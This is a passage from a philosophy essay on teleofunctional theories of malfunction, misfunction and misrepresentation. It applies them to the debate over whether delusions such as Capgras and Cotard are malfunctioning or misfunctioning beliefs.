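Miyazono compares a delusion to a heart that doesn't pump. The comparison helps only if the delusion has the function of a belief. A new belief takes its function from the mechanism that produced it, so we first have to ask whether a damaged mechanism is still a belief-forming mechanism.

Miyazono (2015), in *Delusions as Harmful Malfunctioning Beliefs*, mentions a patient whose brain was damaged in a car accident and who now believes that his father has been replaced. Suppose the accident damaged the mechanism that forms his beliefs, and not just the senses that supply it. That mechanism had produced ordinary beliefs for years, so it is like the heart that stopped after sixty years. It is still a belief-forming mechanism unless the accident destroyed most of its structure.

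Suppose Owen has never had an accident. The same mechanism formed abnormally before he was born, and he has been convinced since childhood that the man raising him has replaced his real father. If the mechanism never had the capacity that selection favoured, the reply about later damage doesn't help. Owen's mechanism belongs to the type only if it satisfies both of Sullivan-Bissett's conditions. It meets the condition on ancestry, but gene expression is a poor guide to the range of structures the other condition permits, because experience also shapes the brain. Two people with the same genes can end up with different neural connections, so the range would also have to cover how a mechanism develops through learning. Sullivan-Bissett could accept this, since she offers gene expression as only one way of specifying the range.

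So far the two men differ only in when the defect arose. But the patient formed his *belief* after the accident damaged his mechanism, so the belief may have been defective from the start, even though the mechanism was not. Suppose the belief has never guided his actions. He says that his father has been replaced, but he has breakfast with the man every day and never wonders where his father is. In that case, we can't say that this state used to work and then broke.

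Under Millikan's production clause, such a belief can still have a function. But not everything a damaged mechanism produces can be a belief. If the patient's mechanism produced only a burst of activity no more organised than a seizure, that burst wouldn't be a belief, just as the lump in the chest isn't a heart. So beliefs must also meet something like condition (a).

The condition is hard to specify because nobody knows what structure all beliefs share. If we instead look at what the state does, and ask whether the patient can report it, reason from it and remember it, we adopt the causal-role functionalist's proposal of a small core, which excludes any state that does none of these things. To keep their advantage, historical theorists need to identify a structure, or a way of producing states, that we could recognise even in a belief that did nothing.

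*On the nature, pathology, and etiology of delusions*, a commentary on Miyazono's book, objects that teleofunctionalism makes it hard to confirm that delusions are beliefs. There is some indirect evidence about the mechanism that produces a delusion. If the patient still forms ordinary beliefs about the weather and the time of his next appointment, and the same mechanism produces them, then that mechanism still forms beliefs. But it may also produce guesses and daydreams, so we would still need evidence that it produced the delusion in the way it produces beliefs.

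## Telling malfunction from other kinds of failure

A donor heart packed in ice for transplant does not pump blood, but there may be nothing wrong with it. In *Monothematic Delusions are Misfunctioning Beliefs*, Sullivan-Bissett calls this a *misfunction*, which occurs when a sound item fails to perform its function because conditions are not historically normal. She reserves *malfunction* for cases where the item itself is faulty. The distinction matters in medicine because, as Garson points out, researchers who say a part is malfunctioning often mean that it is the part to treat.

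Historically normal conditions are those that an explanation of earlier successes has to include, and they need not be common. For a sperm, they include an ovum within reach. A sperm that swims well but never finds an ovum has therefore misfunctioned, as nearly all sperm do.

### An order for the diagnosis

Finding something wrong with the surroundings doesn't clear the item, because a malformed heart can also be in a cold box. We need to know what the item would have done in better conditions. If an item did not do F, a workable order is:

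1. **Is the item defective?** Would it have done F in historically normal conditions, with the other parts of the system in order? If so, it is sound, and the cause lies elsewhere (steps 2 and 3). If not, go to step 4.
2. **Were the surroundings historically abnormal?**
3. **Did another part of the system fail?**
4. **Has the function lapsed?** If it has, nothing has gone wrong. If it hasn't, the item has malfunctioned.

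| Case | Is the item sound? | Why F did not happen | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm that never reaches an egg | yes | no ovum within reach | misfunction |
| Heart in a cold box | yes | no warm body around it | misfunction |
| Heart with a ruptured artery | yes | blood escapes through the artery | heart misfunctions, artery malfunctions |
| Heart that formed with a hole in its wall | no | the hole | malfunction |
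| Adult without the suckling instinct | no longer able to do F | F is no longer due | lapsed function |

Sullivan-Bissett explained the suckling case by saying that adults are not in the historically normal circumstances for suckling. This works only if being an infant counts as a circumstance, because giving an adult milk will not bring the instinct back. It seems simpler to say that selection favoured the instinct because it fed infants, so its function ends when infancy does. Lacking the instinct is then a defect in a newborn but not in her mother. Some researchers think that suckling and later feeding depend on separate systems. If they are right, the adult's feeding system has not even lost an ability.

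The same steps apply to beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett imagines a reader who checks that an encyclopedia is reputable and then looks something up in it. Because of a misprint, the entry states the opposite of what its editors intended, and the reader believes it. The mechanism that formed this belief would have produced a true one if the entry had been correct. It evolved in surroundings where few sources both seemed this reliable and were wrong by accident, so she counts this as a misfunction.

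### Why Millikan thinks malfunction is rare

Millikan thinks most failures are like the sperm's. Many items can do their work only with help from the environment or from other parts of the animal, and they usually fail because this help is missing, not because they are broken. She likewise attributes most cognitive failures to outside conditions that are not historically normal. In her view, an item malfunctions only if there are "abnormalities in the constitution of the device itself".

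Malfunction is not rare, since hospitals treat defective organs every day. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, but this shows only that misfunction is common. We could conclude that there is hardly any true malfunction if we also blamed each defect on the conditions that produced it, as Millikan does with the heart that developed abnormally because of radiation, since almost every defect has some such cause.

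It seems better to separate the location of a defect from its cause, as Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) do in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*. They hold that a part malfunctions when damage, disease or breakdown within it makes it unable to perform its function, even if the cause is external, such as a pathogen.

Everyday errors in thinking are harder to classify. People miscount, forget things and draw bad inferences, often when they are tired or hungry. Sullivan-Bissett mentions three ways to describe such errors. They may be minor malfunctions, or tiredness may count as an abnormal condition outside the belief-forming mechanism, or the mechanism may simply have limits, since evolution doesn't produce perfect designs. If the errors come from such limits, a sound mechanism has failed in normal conditions while every other part was working, which the four steps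 do not cover. If selection favoured a mechanism because it was right nine times out of ten, an occasional error doesn't show that anything has malfunctioned.

### How far a function reaches

A diagnosis also depends on how we describe the function. By pumping, the heart circulates blood, which brings nutrients to cells and keeps its owner alive. When an artery bursts, the heart may still pump for a while, but it no longer does the rest properly. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue that pumping is the heart's only function here, and that the later effects are benefits of pumping or functions of larger systems.

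They argue that different parts of a body are supposed to do different things. If keeping us alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and lungs, so all three would have the same function.

Fagerberg and Garson also argue from how we repair things. When a car won't start, no part of its engine is helping to move it, but a mechanic should not replace the crankshaft if the fault is elsewhere. Neander made the same point in a 1995 paper about malfunction and misrepresentation. If an animal is infertile because her Fallopian tubes are blocked, her ovaries are not helping her to conceive, but biologists do not say that the ovaries are malfunctioning. Neander still counted all of an organ's useful effects as functions, but held that the organ malfunctions only when it can't perform the most specific one. Fagerberg and Garson find this needlessly complicated.

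Garson and Fagerberg also deny that a sound item ever fails to perform its function. Garson had once written that an unplugged toaster can't perform its function, although it isn't dysfunctional. He and Fagerberg now say that a toaster has a response function, which is to heat its coils when someone presses the lever *and* the power is on. An unplugged toaster that stays cold is performing this function, whereas one that heated up in a box in the attic would not be. By the same reasoning, the heart in the cold box is presumably performing its function, so there is no need for a category of misfunction.

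This makes diagnosis simpler, but if we could add any missing condition to the description of the function, nothing would count as a failure. We therefore have to decide which conditions belong in the description, and the obvious candidates are the historically normal ones. We would then be drawing the same distinction between a broken toaster and an unplugged one in different words. The argument about shared functions is also too weak to rule out everything beyond pumping, since the liver does not circulate blood.

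The restriction to immediate effects also conflicts with the theories of Millikan and Papineau. On those theories, Nadia's desire is for a photograph of the heron because its function is to get the heron photographed, and getting the heron photographed is not the most immediate effect of anything in her brain.

Other philosophers take the opposite view, that an item's surroundings can make it dysfunctional. They identify an item's function with a disposition that selection favoured, and count the item as dysfunctional if it lacks that disposition. Suppose biting flies evolved so that stripes no longer put them off. Zebras' stripes would look the same but would have lost the disposition to deter flies.

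On this view, whether a failure is a malfunction depends on whether the obstacle lasts, not on whether it is inside the item. People who get off a fast merry-go-round are briefly dizzy from an internal cause, but their sense of balance isn't dysfunctional. The heart in the cold box gives this view some support, because the obstacle is partly internal (the heart itself is cold) and yet warming the heart removes it. Those who hold this view still use the word "defect" for a part that needs repair, so their disagreement with Garson about the zebra is partly about words.

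Jerome Wakefield, known for defining mental disorders as harmful dysfunctions, gives a harder case. A newly hatched gosling's brain forms a lasting image of the first large moving thing it sees, normally its mother, and the gosling then follows whatever the image represents. Wakefield imagines a gosling that sees a porcupine first. He thinks something in this gosling is dysfunctional, because it would keep looking for a porcupine even with its mother beside it.

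Fagerberg and Garson reply that it is hard to find the dysfunctional part. The imprinting mechanism worked properly, and would have produced the right image if the mother had appeared first. They suggest that the image gets its function from that mechanism, so its function is to make the gosling follow porcupines, and it performs that function.

They do not insist on this account of the image, and another is possible. When the chameleon's mechanism produced the wrong pattern on grey rock, the blotches still had the function of hiding the animal. The gosling's image may likewise have the function of making it follow its mother. If so, a sound mechanism in bad conditions has produced a defective image, which stays defective after conditions return to normal. We therefore have to specify whether a diagnosis concerns the mechanism or its product, because one can be defective when the other is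 not.

### Going wrong without a fault

Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, distinguish four ways in which things can go wrong for an organism. Oderberg and colleagues describe them with these examples:

- A mechanism breaks down. Because of a mutation, a mouse lacks the hormone leptin and eats until it is obese.
- The mechanism works, but selection did not favour it in this environment. Male glow-worms find females by their light, and can't find them in a brightly lit city.
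- The environment is of the right sort but has become harsh. A plant in a poor spot grows and flowers less, although its ways of coping are all working.
- Everything works and the environment is suitable, but the organism developed for conditions that have changed. A water flea is born with costly protective parts after its predators have declined.

In Sullivan-Bissett's terms, the mouse has malfunctioned and the glow-worm's way of finding mates has misfunctioned. Neither word fits the plant or the water flea well, because their traits work as they should and the organisms still do badly.

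Fagerberg and Garson read Matthewson and Griffiths as counting all four kinds of failure as dysfunctions that could amount to disease, though they admit the text is ambiguous. They object that a passenger strapped into an aircraft seat and frightened by a film would have something wrong with him, because his fear can't make him run away. This is a good reason not to call all four dysfunctions, but the four are still worth distinguishing.

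Oderberg and colleagues add the category of *mistakes*, which an organism makes when it does something that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment. A broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball is making a mistake, but she is not malfunctioning, because healthy hens can't tell golf balls from eggs. An animal crushed by an avalanche has not made a mistake, because being crushed is not something it did. They call such cases *mere failures*.

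They also object to theories that judge malfunction only by the environment in which selection took place. A polar bear left in the Sahara will soon overheat and die, but on Garson's earlier account it is not malfunctioning, because its organs could do their work in the Arctic. The difficulty eases if a historical theorist separates two stages. At first the bear's organs are sound but the conditions are wrong, so the theorist can say that they misfunction. Later the heat damages the organs so badly that they would not work in the Arctic either, and the theorist can then say that they malfunction.

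### False without being faulty

Unlike a heart, a mental state can be false, and the philosopher John Haugeland doubted that a biological theory could distinguish falsehood from malfunction. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses Haugeland's example of an insect-eating bird whose species evolved where most yellow butterflies were poisonous and most others were not. The bird has a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow butterflies. In good light, a healthy bird avoids one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. Haugeland argues that a biological theory has no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because on such a theory the bird's state can mean only what normally causes it.

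Toribio replies that the bird uses yellow as a sign of poison in looking for food, and that here the sign has misled it. The bird has made a mistake although nothing in it is broken. She compares this to an optical illusion that makes her see ten steps outside her house when there are twelve. Malfunction and misrepresentation can therefore occur together or separately:

| | Correct representation | Misrepresentation |
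|---|---|---|
| **No malfunction** | She sees all twelve steps | An illusion makes her see ten |
| **Malfunction** | Damage makes a man see everything as red, and he is looking at a ripe tomato | A neural accident gives her double vision |

Toribio's own example of malfunction without misrepresentation is a fall caused by arthritis when she has seen the steps correctly. But arthritis affects the joints, which don't represent anything. The man looking at the tomato is a better example, because the faulty system itself produces the correct representation.

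Misrepresentation without malfunction can be common. In *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, Artiga (2014) argues that theories like Millikan's allow for states that regularly misrepresent, and uses cockroaches and crickets as examples. These insects have rear appendages that sense moving air and can trigger an escape. If the state that moving air produces means that a predator is near, and most puffs of air come from something else, the state is usually wrong even in a healthy insect.

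Toribio thinks these theories still leave something out. She describes Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learnt that Paris is larger than St Louis. He then asserts that St Louis is larger than London. We can say that Joe should have done better, which we can't say of the bird. Toribio calls Joe's kind of mistake a *cognitive error*, and argues that success and failure in practical tasks can't explain it. She may be right that blame needs a further explanation, but we can recognise that Joe has a false belief without deciding whether he is to blame.

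### What the toad's brain represents

Haugeland's bird has made a mistake if its state means *poisonous*, but not if it means *yellow*. On a consumer-based theory, what a representation means depends on how it is used. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up, and to a snake alarm by looking down. Each call represents the circumstance in which that response would help the monkey survive.

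Neander's theory is producer-based. In *A Mark of the Mental*, a review of Neander's 2017 book of the same name, Martinez gives the theory's basic formula: a sensory state R has the content *there's C* if and only if the system that produces it has the function of producing R-type events in response to C-type events, because they are C.

Philosophers have long applied these theories to the frog, which snaps at small dark things that move past it. In the frog's natural surroundings these are often edible insects, so on a consumer-based reading the state that triggers the snap means something like *food*. Neander proposed in 1995 that it means *small dark moving thing* instead. If a healthy frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, the frog is mistaken on the first reading but not on the second.

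In her book, Neander discusses the toad, whose visual system the German biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert had studied. Ewert moved cardboard shapes around a toad and counted how often it turned towards them. Lengthening a narrow strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, made the toad turn more often, up to a limit. Lengthening a strip that stood on end and moved sideways made the toad turn less often. Large moving squares tended to make toads crouch or back away.

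Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, reports that cells in the toad's retina respond to moving things, but the pattern of their responses doesn't match the toad's behaviour. The closest match is in the T5-2 cells of the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. Their firing makes the toad turn towards the corresponding place in its field of view. Neander takes this firing to represent *a moving worm-like thing* at that place.

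Ewert also studied toads with lesions in the thalamic-pretectal region, which normally inhibits the tectum. These toads treated large moving objects as prey, even ones that would frighten a healthy toad, and they no longer distinguished a strip moving lengthwise from one moving sideways. The two theories judge the toads' states as follows:

| Toad | What it turns towards | Consumer-based: *food* | Producer-based: *moving worm-like thing* |
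|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | worm crawling past | true | true |
| Healthy | cardboard strip moving lengthwise | false | true |
| Lesioned | large cardboard square | false | false |
| Lesioned | worm held upright and moved sideways | true | false |
| Lesioned | worm crawling past | true | true |

The lesion is a defect on both theories, but they differ on two of the five representations. When a healthy toad turns towards the strip, its state is false on the consumer-based reading, although nothing in the toad is broken. On Neander's reading the state is true, and the only failure is that the toad gets no meal. When the lesioned toad turns towards the upright worm, its state is true on the consumer-based reading, because there is food, but false on Neander's, because it misrepresents the shape. In the last row, a malfunctioning system produces a true representation on both theories.

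In a lesioned toad, the T5-2 cells may themselves be sound but no longer receive the inhibition they used to get. In that case the cells misfunction because another region is damaged, while the larger system for recognising prey malfunctions.

Neander prefers the worm-like reading because the cells would not fire at prey that did not look like a moving worm. Egan thinks this settles the dispute among historical theorists.

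Martinez is less convinced. He points out that people may reasonably say that a toad responds to bugs *by* responding to how they look, so *bug* would fit Neander's formula too. He also argues that if content depends on what the cells can discriminate, it is hard to see why they represent something in front of the toad and not the pattern of light on its retina, since they carry at least as much information about the light.

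Under Neander's rule, a state represents C and not Q if it has the function of responding to Cs by responding to Qs, but not the other way round. The toad responds to worm-like things by responding to light, so its state represents the worm-like thing and not the light. Neander applies the rule only to contents that already satisfy her formula. Without this restriction, the rule might seem to favour *food*, since the toad arguably responds to food by responding to worm-like things. Whether *food* satisfies the formula depends on what counts as responding to something because it is food, and Martinez thinks that this varies with context.

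Egan also objects more generally that cognitive scientists can identify errors without appealing to selection. Suppose we give an adding machine 57 and 43, and it goes into the state that stands for 99. It has miscomputed. If damage instead puts it into a state that doesn't stand for any number, it has simply malfunctioned. Both judgements follow from treating the machine as an adder, and neither depends on its history.

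This seems right about a machine that usually adds correctly, because its successes are the evidence that it is an adder. But if a machine has never added correctly, its performance gives us no reason to call it an adder. We might need to know how it came to exist before we could say it is a broken adder rather than a working machine for doing something else.

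## Applying the test to delusions

The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines a delusion as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. Many philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs at all, because some of them do so little of what beliefs normally do. Delusions are therefore a good test for a theory on which a state can belong to a kind even when it fails to perform that kind's function.

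### How people with delusions behave

The Capgras delusion is the belief that an impostor has taken the place of someone familiar, usually someone close. Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe Alan Davies, a British teacher who came to believe after a car crash that his wife had died in it and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He felt uncomfortable around her and successfully sued the other driver for the distress. Miyazono and Bortolotti cite reports of other patients who attacked or killed the supposed impostors.

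Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe a gentler case. DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident, said that the man who looked exactly like his father was an impostor. He had a weaker version of this delusion about his mother. Yet he called the impostor "a nice guy" and suggested that his father might have hired the man to take care of him. Another patient treated his wife's supposed double kindly and with some affection.

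It isn't always clear whether someone is acting on a delusion. *Capgras syndrome and poor facial emotion recognition* (Zrelli, Bergaoui and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who was convinced that her daughters were dead and that clowns had taken their places. She threatened her husband with a knife, but he was not one of the supposed clowns.

People with the Cotard delusion believe that they are dead or do not exist. Some of them lie still, refuse to eat or wash, and speak in a gloomy, hollow voice. But one young woman, whom researchers call LU, maintained that she was dead while accepting that dead people can't move or talk.

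### The argument from causal role

Miyazono and Bortolotti set out the main argument against counting delusions as beliefs:

1. Many delusions do not play the causal role of beliefs.
2. A mental state is a belief only if it plays that role.
3. So many delusions are not beliefs.

Cases like these support the clinical premise (1). LU's delusion did not fit her other beliefs, and the man who was kind to his wife's double lacked the actions and feelings one would expect. The premise about roles (2) follows from the token-role test.

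Philosophers who deny that delusions are ordinary beliefs disagree about what they are instead. Gregory Currie thinks they are imaginings. Andy Egan calls them "bimaginations", states with some features of belief and some of imagination. Schwitzgebel places them between believing and not believing, where he also places Kaipeng's view of death. Keith Frankish compares them to acceptances, which are policies that a person openly endorses but that an observer would not infer from her behaviour. A barrister who accepts her client's innocence for the length of a trial is in roughly this state.

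Patients assert their delusions sincerely and, if asked, usually say that they believe them, which is an obvious difficulty for Currie. He can reply that they are wrong about their own states, and only imagine that they believe. The blog post *Imagination and delusion* objects that we could then say the same about a man who confessed to the police that he had abused his daughters, on the basis of supposedly recovered memories. It is hard to find any difference between what his state did and what a belief does. The objection is strong for delusions that lead to acts with serious consequences for the patient. One man, for example, thought he had a second head and ended up in hospital after trying to shoot it. The objection is weaker for delusions that patients only talk about, which Currie's and Frankish's proposals fit best.

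Defenders of the view that delusions are beliefs can reject either premise. Miyazono explains that Bortolotti had rejected the clinical premise, and that he himself set out to reject the premise about roles. Their joint paper rejects both premises.

They dispute the clinical premise by pointing out that a belief leads to action only when a person is motivated to act. Schizophrenia often comes with depression, flattened emotions and a loss of confidence, all of which weaken motivation. Some delusions also leave a person little to do. Someone with the Cotard delusion can lie still, but she can't behave as if she were dead. People without delusions also often fail to act on their beliefs.

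This may explain much of the inaction in schizophrenia, but it is less helpful for delusions that follow brain injury. Miyazono and Bortolotti themselves quote Tony Stone and Andrew Young, who suggest that a mismatch between words and actions may be typical of these delusions. DS was alert and did not seem depressed. But his friendliness may not have conflicted with his delusion. If he thought his father had hired a kind man to take care of him, he had no reason to be hostile. How someone acts on a belief depends on his other beliefs, so some patients who seem to ignore their delusions may be acting on them.

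LU's case is different, because she accepted two things that plainly conflict. If her delusion was a belief, it failed to do part of what beliefs normally do. Miyazono allows for such beliefs by rejecting the premise about roles.

### Miyazono's answer and the test it needs

Miyazono (2022), in *Précis of Delusions and Beliefs*, summarises the theory from his book. He argues that, on the historical test, delusions have the functions of beliefs but fail to perform some of them, so they are malfunctioning beliefs, just as diseased hearts are malfunctioning hearts. He thinks the idea extends to other disorders, and that pathological anxiety, for example, may be malfunctioning anxiety.

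To test whether delusions do have these functions, Miyazono and Bortolotti use Millikan's idea that a new state takes its functions from the mechanisms that make and use it. They propose two hypotheses:

- **Same producer:** the mechanisms that produce ordinary beliefs also produce delusions.
- **Same consumer:** the mechanisms that use ordinary beliefs also use delusions.

Ordinary beliefs have the functions of beliefs, so the mechanisms that make and use them must have the corresponding functions. If the same mechanisms make and use delusions, delusions have the functions of beliefs too. A damaged mechanism can still be the same mechanism, so the hypotheses can be true whether or not anything in the mechanisms has broken down.

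### Evidence about the producer

Most of the evidence for the producer hypothesis concerns the experiences that come before a delusion. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed an explanation of the Capgras delusion. We normally recognise the face of someone we know well and also respond to it emotionally. Some people with brain damage can't consciously recognise familiar faces, although their bodies still respond to them. Ellis and Young suggested that the reverse happens in the Capgras delusion. The patient recognises his wife's face but doesn't have the usual emotional response, and tries to make sense of this by concluding that she is an impostor.

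Researchers can test this by passing a very small current between two fingers and measuring how well the skin conducts it. Emotional arousal improves conduction by raising the level of sweat in the skin's ducts, even if the person isn't visibly sweating. In most people, a familiar face produces a considerably larger response than a stranger's, usually within five seconds.

Ellis and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, compared five people with the delusion, five middle-aged members of the public and five psychiatric patients on similar antipsychotic drugs. Unlike both other groups, the people with the delusion showed no greater autonomic response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. They responded normally to tones, so they did not have a general lack of response.

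This is what Ellis and Young had predicted, but the study was very small, as *Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces* points out. Ellis and Lewis add that the patients' skin responses to faces were low overall, and that the published comparison uses scores corrected for range.

Hirstein and Ramachandran tested DS in three sessions and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. His average responses, in microsiemens, were:

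| Session | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 (7 trials) | 0.03 (8 trials) |
| 2 | 0.64 (3 trials) | 0.55 (13 trials) |
| 3 | 0.46 (7 trials) | 0.72 (16 trials) |

Five of the six student controls responded significantly more to familiar faces. But with so few trials, the test could easily have missed a real difference in DS. In the first session, his average response to familiar faces was four times his response to strangers.

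Better evidence is that these delusions depend on particular senses. DS's parents said that he never treated them as impostors on the telephone. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, by Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, describes a patient with the opposite pattern, whose Capgras delusion concerned voices. The patient's skin responded to familiar faces but not to familiar voices.

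Abnormal experience may also lead to delusions in schizophrenia. Shitij Kapur suggests that a disturbance in the brain chemical dopamine makes unimportant events seem striking and meaningful, and that patients form delusions to explain these experiences.

Miyazono and Bortolotti argue that one of the mechanisms behind ordinary beliefs produces beliefs in response to experience. They conclude that the producer hypothesis is very likely true, since delusions also seem to be responses to experience.

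Currie could accept all these measurements, however. A strange experience might lead someone to *imagine* an impostor, and the skin tests don't identify the mechanism that turns the experience into a delusion. The timing of DS's delusion is more helpful. It arose when he saw his parents but not when he only heard them, and he doesn't seem to have had any choice in this. Beliefs based on perception normally arise this way, whereas we can usually choose what we imagine.

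DS's delusion also responded for a while to what he was told. His father told him that he was the real father and had sent the impostor to China. DS then said that his father had brought him to the clinic and that the other man had gone, but a week later he said that the impostor had returned. This is some reason to think that a belief-forming mechanism was at work, though the mechanism was not very reliable.

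### What remains unshown about the consumer

In their 2014 paper, Miyazono and Bortolotti offer no similar evidence that the mechanisms that use ordinary beliefs also use delusions. In the summary of his book, Miyazono says that empirical observations support both hypotheses. Some clinical cases fit the consumer hypothesis. People with delusions of persecution avoid situations that would be dangerous if the delusions were true. Miyazono describes a man who believed he had no internal organs and worried that heaven would reject him because he was no longer a proper human being. His delusion seems to have combined with his religious beliefs as an ordinary belief would.

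Delusions that do much less are harder to assess, partly because "use" is ambiguous. If the consumer hypothesis means that the mechanisms actually use the delusion, it is false of any delusion that does nothing, and the theory excludes the cases it was meant to include. If it means only that the mechanisms are *supposed* to use the delusion, a delusion that does nothing can still be a belief, but we can't confirm the hypothesis by watching what the patient does.

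In the commentary on Miyazono's book, Sakakibara objects that delusions would be hard to confirm as beliefs. The objection is fair, but it matters less in practice than in theory. Clinicians diagnose delusions from their effects, including distress, withdrawal and what patients say, so they would never discover a delusion that had no effects. If a patient sincerely asserts a delusion and worries about it, the delusion is probably reaching at least some of the mechanisms that use beliefs.

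But that reply weakens Miyazono's case for the historical test. If every known delusion plays part of a belief's causal role, a causal-role functionalist who requires only a small core of that role can also count them all as beliefs, much as Atkinson argued. The historical test has a clear advantage only for a delusion that plays no part of that role.

### One abnormality or two

If delusions are beliefs, we can ask whether the mechanisms that form them are faulty. Many researchers agree that delusions usually begin with abnormal experiences, but they disagree about whether anything else is abnormal. On the *one-factor theory*, which goes back to the psychologist Brendan Maher, people reach delusions by applying ordinary ways of thinking to these experiences. On the *two-factor theory*, something in how they form or evaluate beliefs is also abnormal.

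*What is Capgras delusion?* (2022) defends the two-factor theory. It proposes that a weak response to a familiar person suggests the idea of an impostor, but that the patient comes to believe it only if their ability to evaluate hypotheses is impaired. Hirstein and Ramachandran also suspected a second injury, perhaps to a mechanism in the right hemisphere that checks beliefs for consistency.

Miyazono argues that the two-factor theory is the best explanation of several findings, none of which is conclusive alone. As Sullivan-Bissett reports his argument, there are four:

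- Patients could explain their experience in better ways, for example as a symptom of illness.
- Some people have the same abnormal experience without developing the delusion.
- Many patients have damage to the right frontal part of the brain.
- Studies have found unusual biases in the reasoning of people with delusions.

Sullivan-Bissett (2022) replies in *Against a second factor* that the one-factor theory never implied that an abnormal experience is enough to cause a delusion. Healthy people differ in their background beliefs and styles of thinking, so we should expect them to draw different conclusions from the same experience. The two-factor theory also doesn't easily explain why many people with *monothematic* delusions, which concern a single theme, have otherwise unremarkable beliefs. If patients were generally bad at choosing explanations, they should have strange beliefs about many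 other things.

DS does not fit this picture neatly. He spoke of a cheque that had gone to "the other DS", and once claimed that there were two Panamas. When he saw a series of photographs of one model, he thought they showed three different women. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that he could not link his memories of separate encounters with the same person. If so, his fault went beyond a missing emotional response, but it may have been in his memory rather than his reasoning.

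The debate is still open. In *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*, a reply to Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof, Nie (2024) concludes that the evidence favours the two-factor theory.

### Are the beliefs malfunctioning or misfunctioning?

In *Monothematic Delusions are Misfunctioning Beliefs*, Sullivan-Bissett accepts that delusions are beliefs and that the mechanisms behind them have the function of producing true beliefs, but she denies that these mechanisms malfunction. In a patient with the Capgras delusion, much as in the reader of the misprinted encyclopedia, a sound mechanism receives misleading information that it did not evolve to handle. The patient's information comes from his own perceptual system, which may well be malfunctioning, but Sullivan-Bissett counts that system as part of the conditions in which the belief-forming mechanisms have to work.

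Miyazono had allowed for this possibility by saying that delusions involve malfunction "directly or indirectly". The malfunction is direct if it is in the belief-forming mechanisms, and indirect if it is in something causally connected with them. Sullivan-Bissett objects that an indirect malfunction is not a malfunction *of belief*. A failing heart can stop the lungs from working well, but that doesn't mean the lungs are malfunctioning. Similarly, if someone who has never seen a stick in water thinks it is bent, their belief isn't malfunctioning.

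In *Are delusions pathological beliefs?*, Bortolotti (2022) raises the similar worry that "no belief is safe" if indirect malfunction is enough. We can seldom rule out that a faulty process contributed to a belief.

These objections seem right. Miyazono compared a delusion to a diseased heart, but if only the patient's perception is faulty, his belief is more like a healthy heart connected to a burst artery. Miyazono could reply that a sound mechanism can make a defective product, as may have happened with the gosling that followed a porcupine. But he would have to explain what is defective about the belief other than that it is false and comes from a bad source, since both are also true of the encyclopedia reader's belief.

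Whether the belief-forming mechanisms themselves malfunction depends on the second factor. Sullivan-Bissett considers three kinds of proposal.

**Performance errors.** Philip Gerrans suggests that patients can evaluate their beliefs properly but don't, possibly because of whatever causes their distressing experiences. Carolina Flores similarly argues that such experiences and patients' motives mask their ability to respond to evidence. Sullivan-Bissett replies that an ability is misfunctioning when bad conditions prevent someone from using it. This reply is convincing as long as the obstacle is outside the belief-forming mechanisms.

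**Biases.** In a well-known experiment, researchers draw beads from one of two jars with two colours in opposite proportions, such as 80 to 20 and 20 to 80. Participants say when they are confident which jar it is. Some studies found that people with delusions decide after seeing fewer beads, which suggests that they jump to conclusions. But Sullivan-Bissett finds little evidence of this in monothematic delusions. She also cites a 2023 study by Justin Sulik and colleagues, who found that the link between jumping to conclusions and delusion-like beliefs shrank sharply or disappeared when they excluded careless participants.

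Other researchers point to biases in how people explain good and bad events, such as blaming others when things go wrong. Sullivan-Bissett replies that such biases are common in everyday life, and that people with delusions do not have them to an abnormal degree.

Miyazono prefers to explain delusions by a bias towards fitting new observations into one's beliefs at the expense of keeping old ones. Sullivan-Bissett objects that some patients deny that an arm is paralysed although they can see that it doesn't move, so they give too *little* weight to what they observe. She adds that people with the bias Miyazono proposes should be taken in by visual illusions more often than others, and there is no evidence that people with delusions are. The paralysis cases show that this bias can't explain every delusion, but they don't rule out that it plays a part in the Capgras delusion.

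Max Coltheart has proposed that damage to the right frontal lobe impairs the mechanism that evaluates beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett points out that damage doesn't always cause malfunction, since a thumb with a bad paper cut may still move well enough. She also argues that people with delusions resist evidence no more than conspiracy theorists or people who deceive themselves. Some patients eventually give up their delusions because of the evidence, and others can see how implausible their stories are. When researchers asked one man with the Capgras delusion what he would think if someone else told his story, he replied, "I would find it extremely hard to believe."

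This man could recognise an implausible story, yet he went on believing it. His answer is evidence against a deficit in recognising implausibility. But Bortolotti describes a later version of Coltheart's theory in which the deficit is an inability to reject a belief one has already adopted, and the man's answer is compatible with that. Sullivan-Bissett admits that the man's abilities may be compatible with a deficit, though she thinks they make one less plausible.

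Sullivan-Bissett's standard for malfunction is also demanding. A fault in the belief-forming mechanisms counts against her view only if it departs from how selection shaped them *and* is statistically unusual. But on the historical view a fault is still a fault if everyone has it, just as the epidemic could not change what pain is. Sullivan-Bissett can accept this. She calls common errors of reasoning "everyday malfunctions", if they are malfunctions at all, and allows that they may contribute to delusions. But she denies that a further malfunction sets delusions apart from other irrational beliefs. This conclusion is more modest than the one her paper's title suggests, and her arguments support it better.

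Her disagreement with Miyazono is therefore partly about words and partly about facts:

| What is wrong with the patient | Miyazono's diagnosis | Sullivan-Bissett's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the experience is abnormal | malfunctioning belief (indirectly) | misfunctioning belief |
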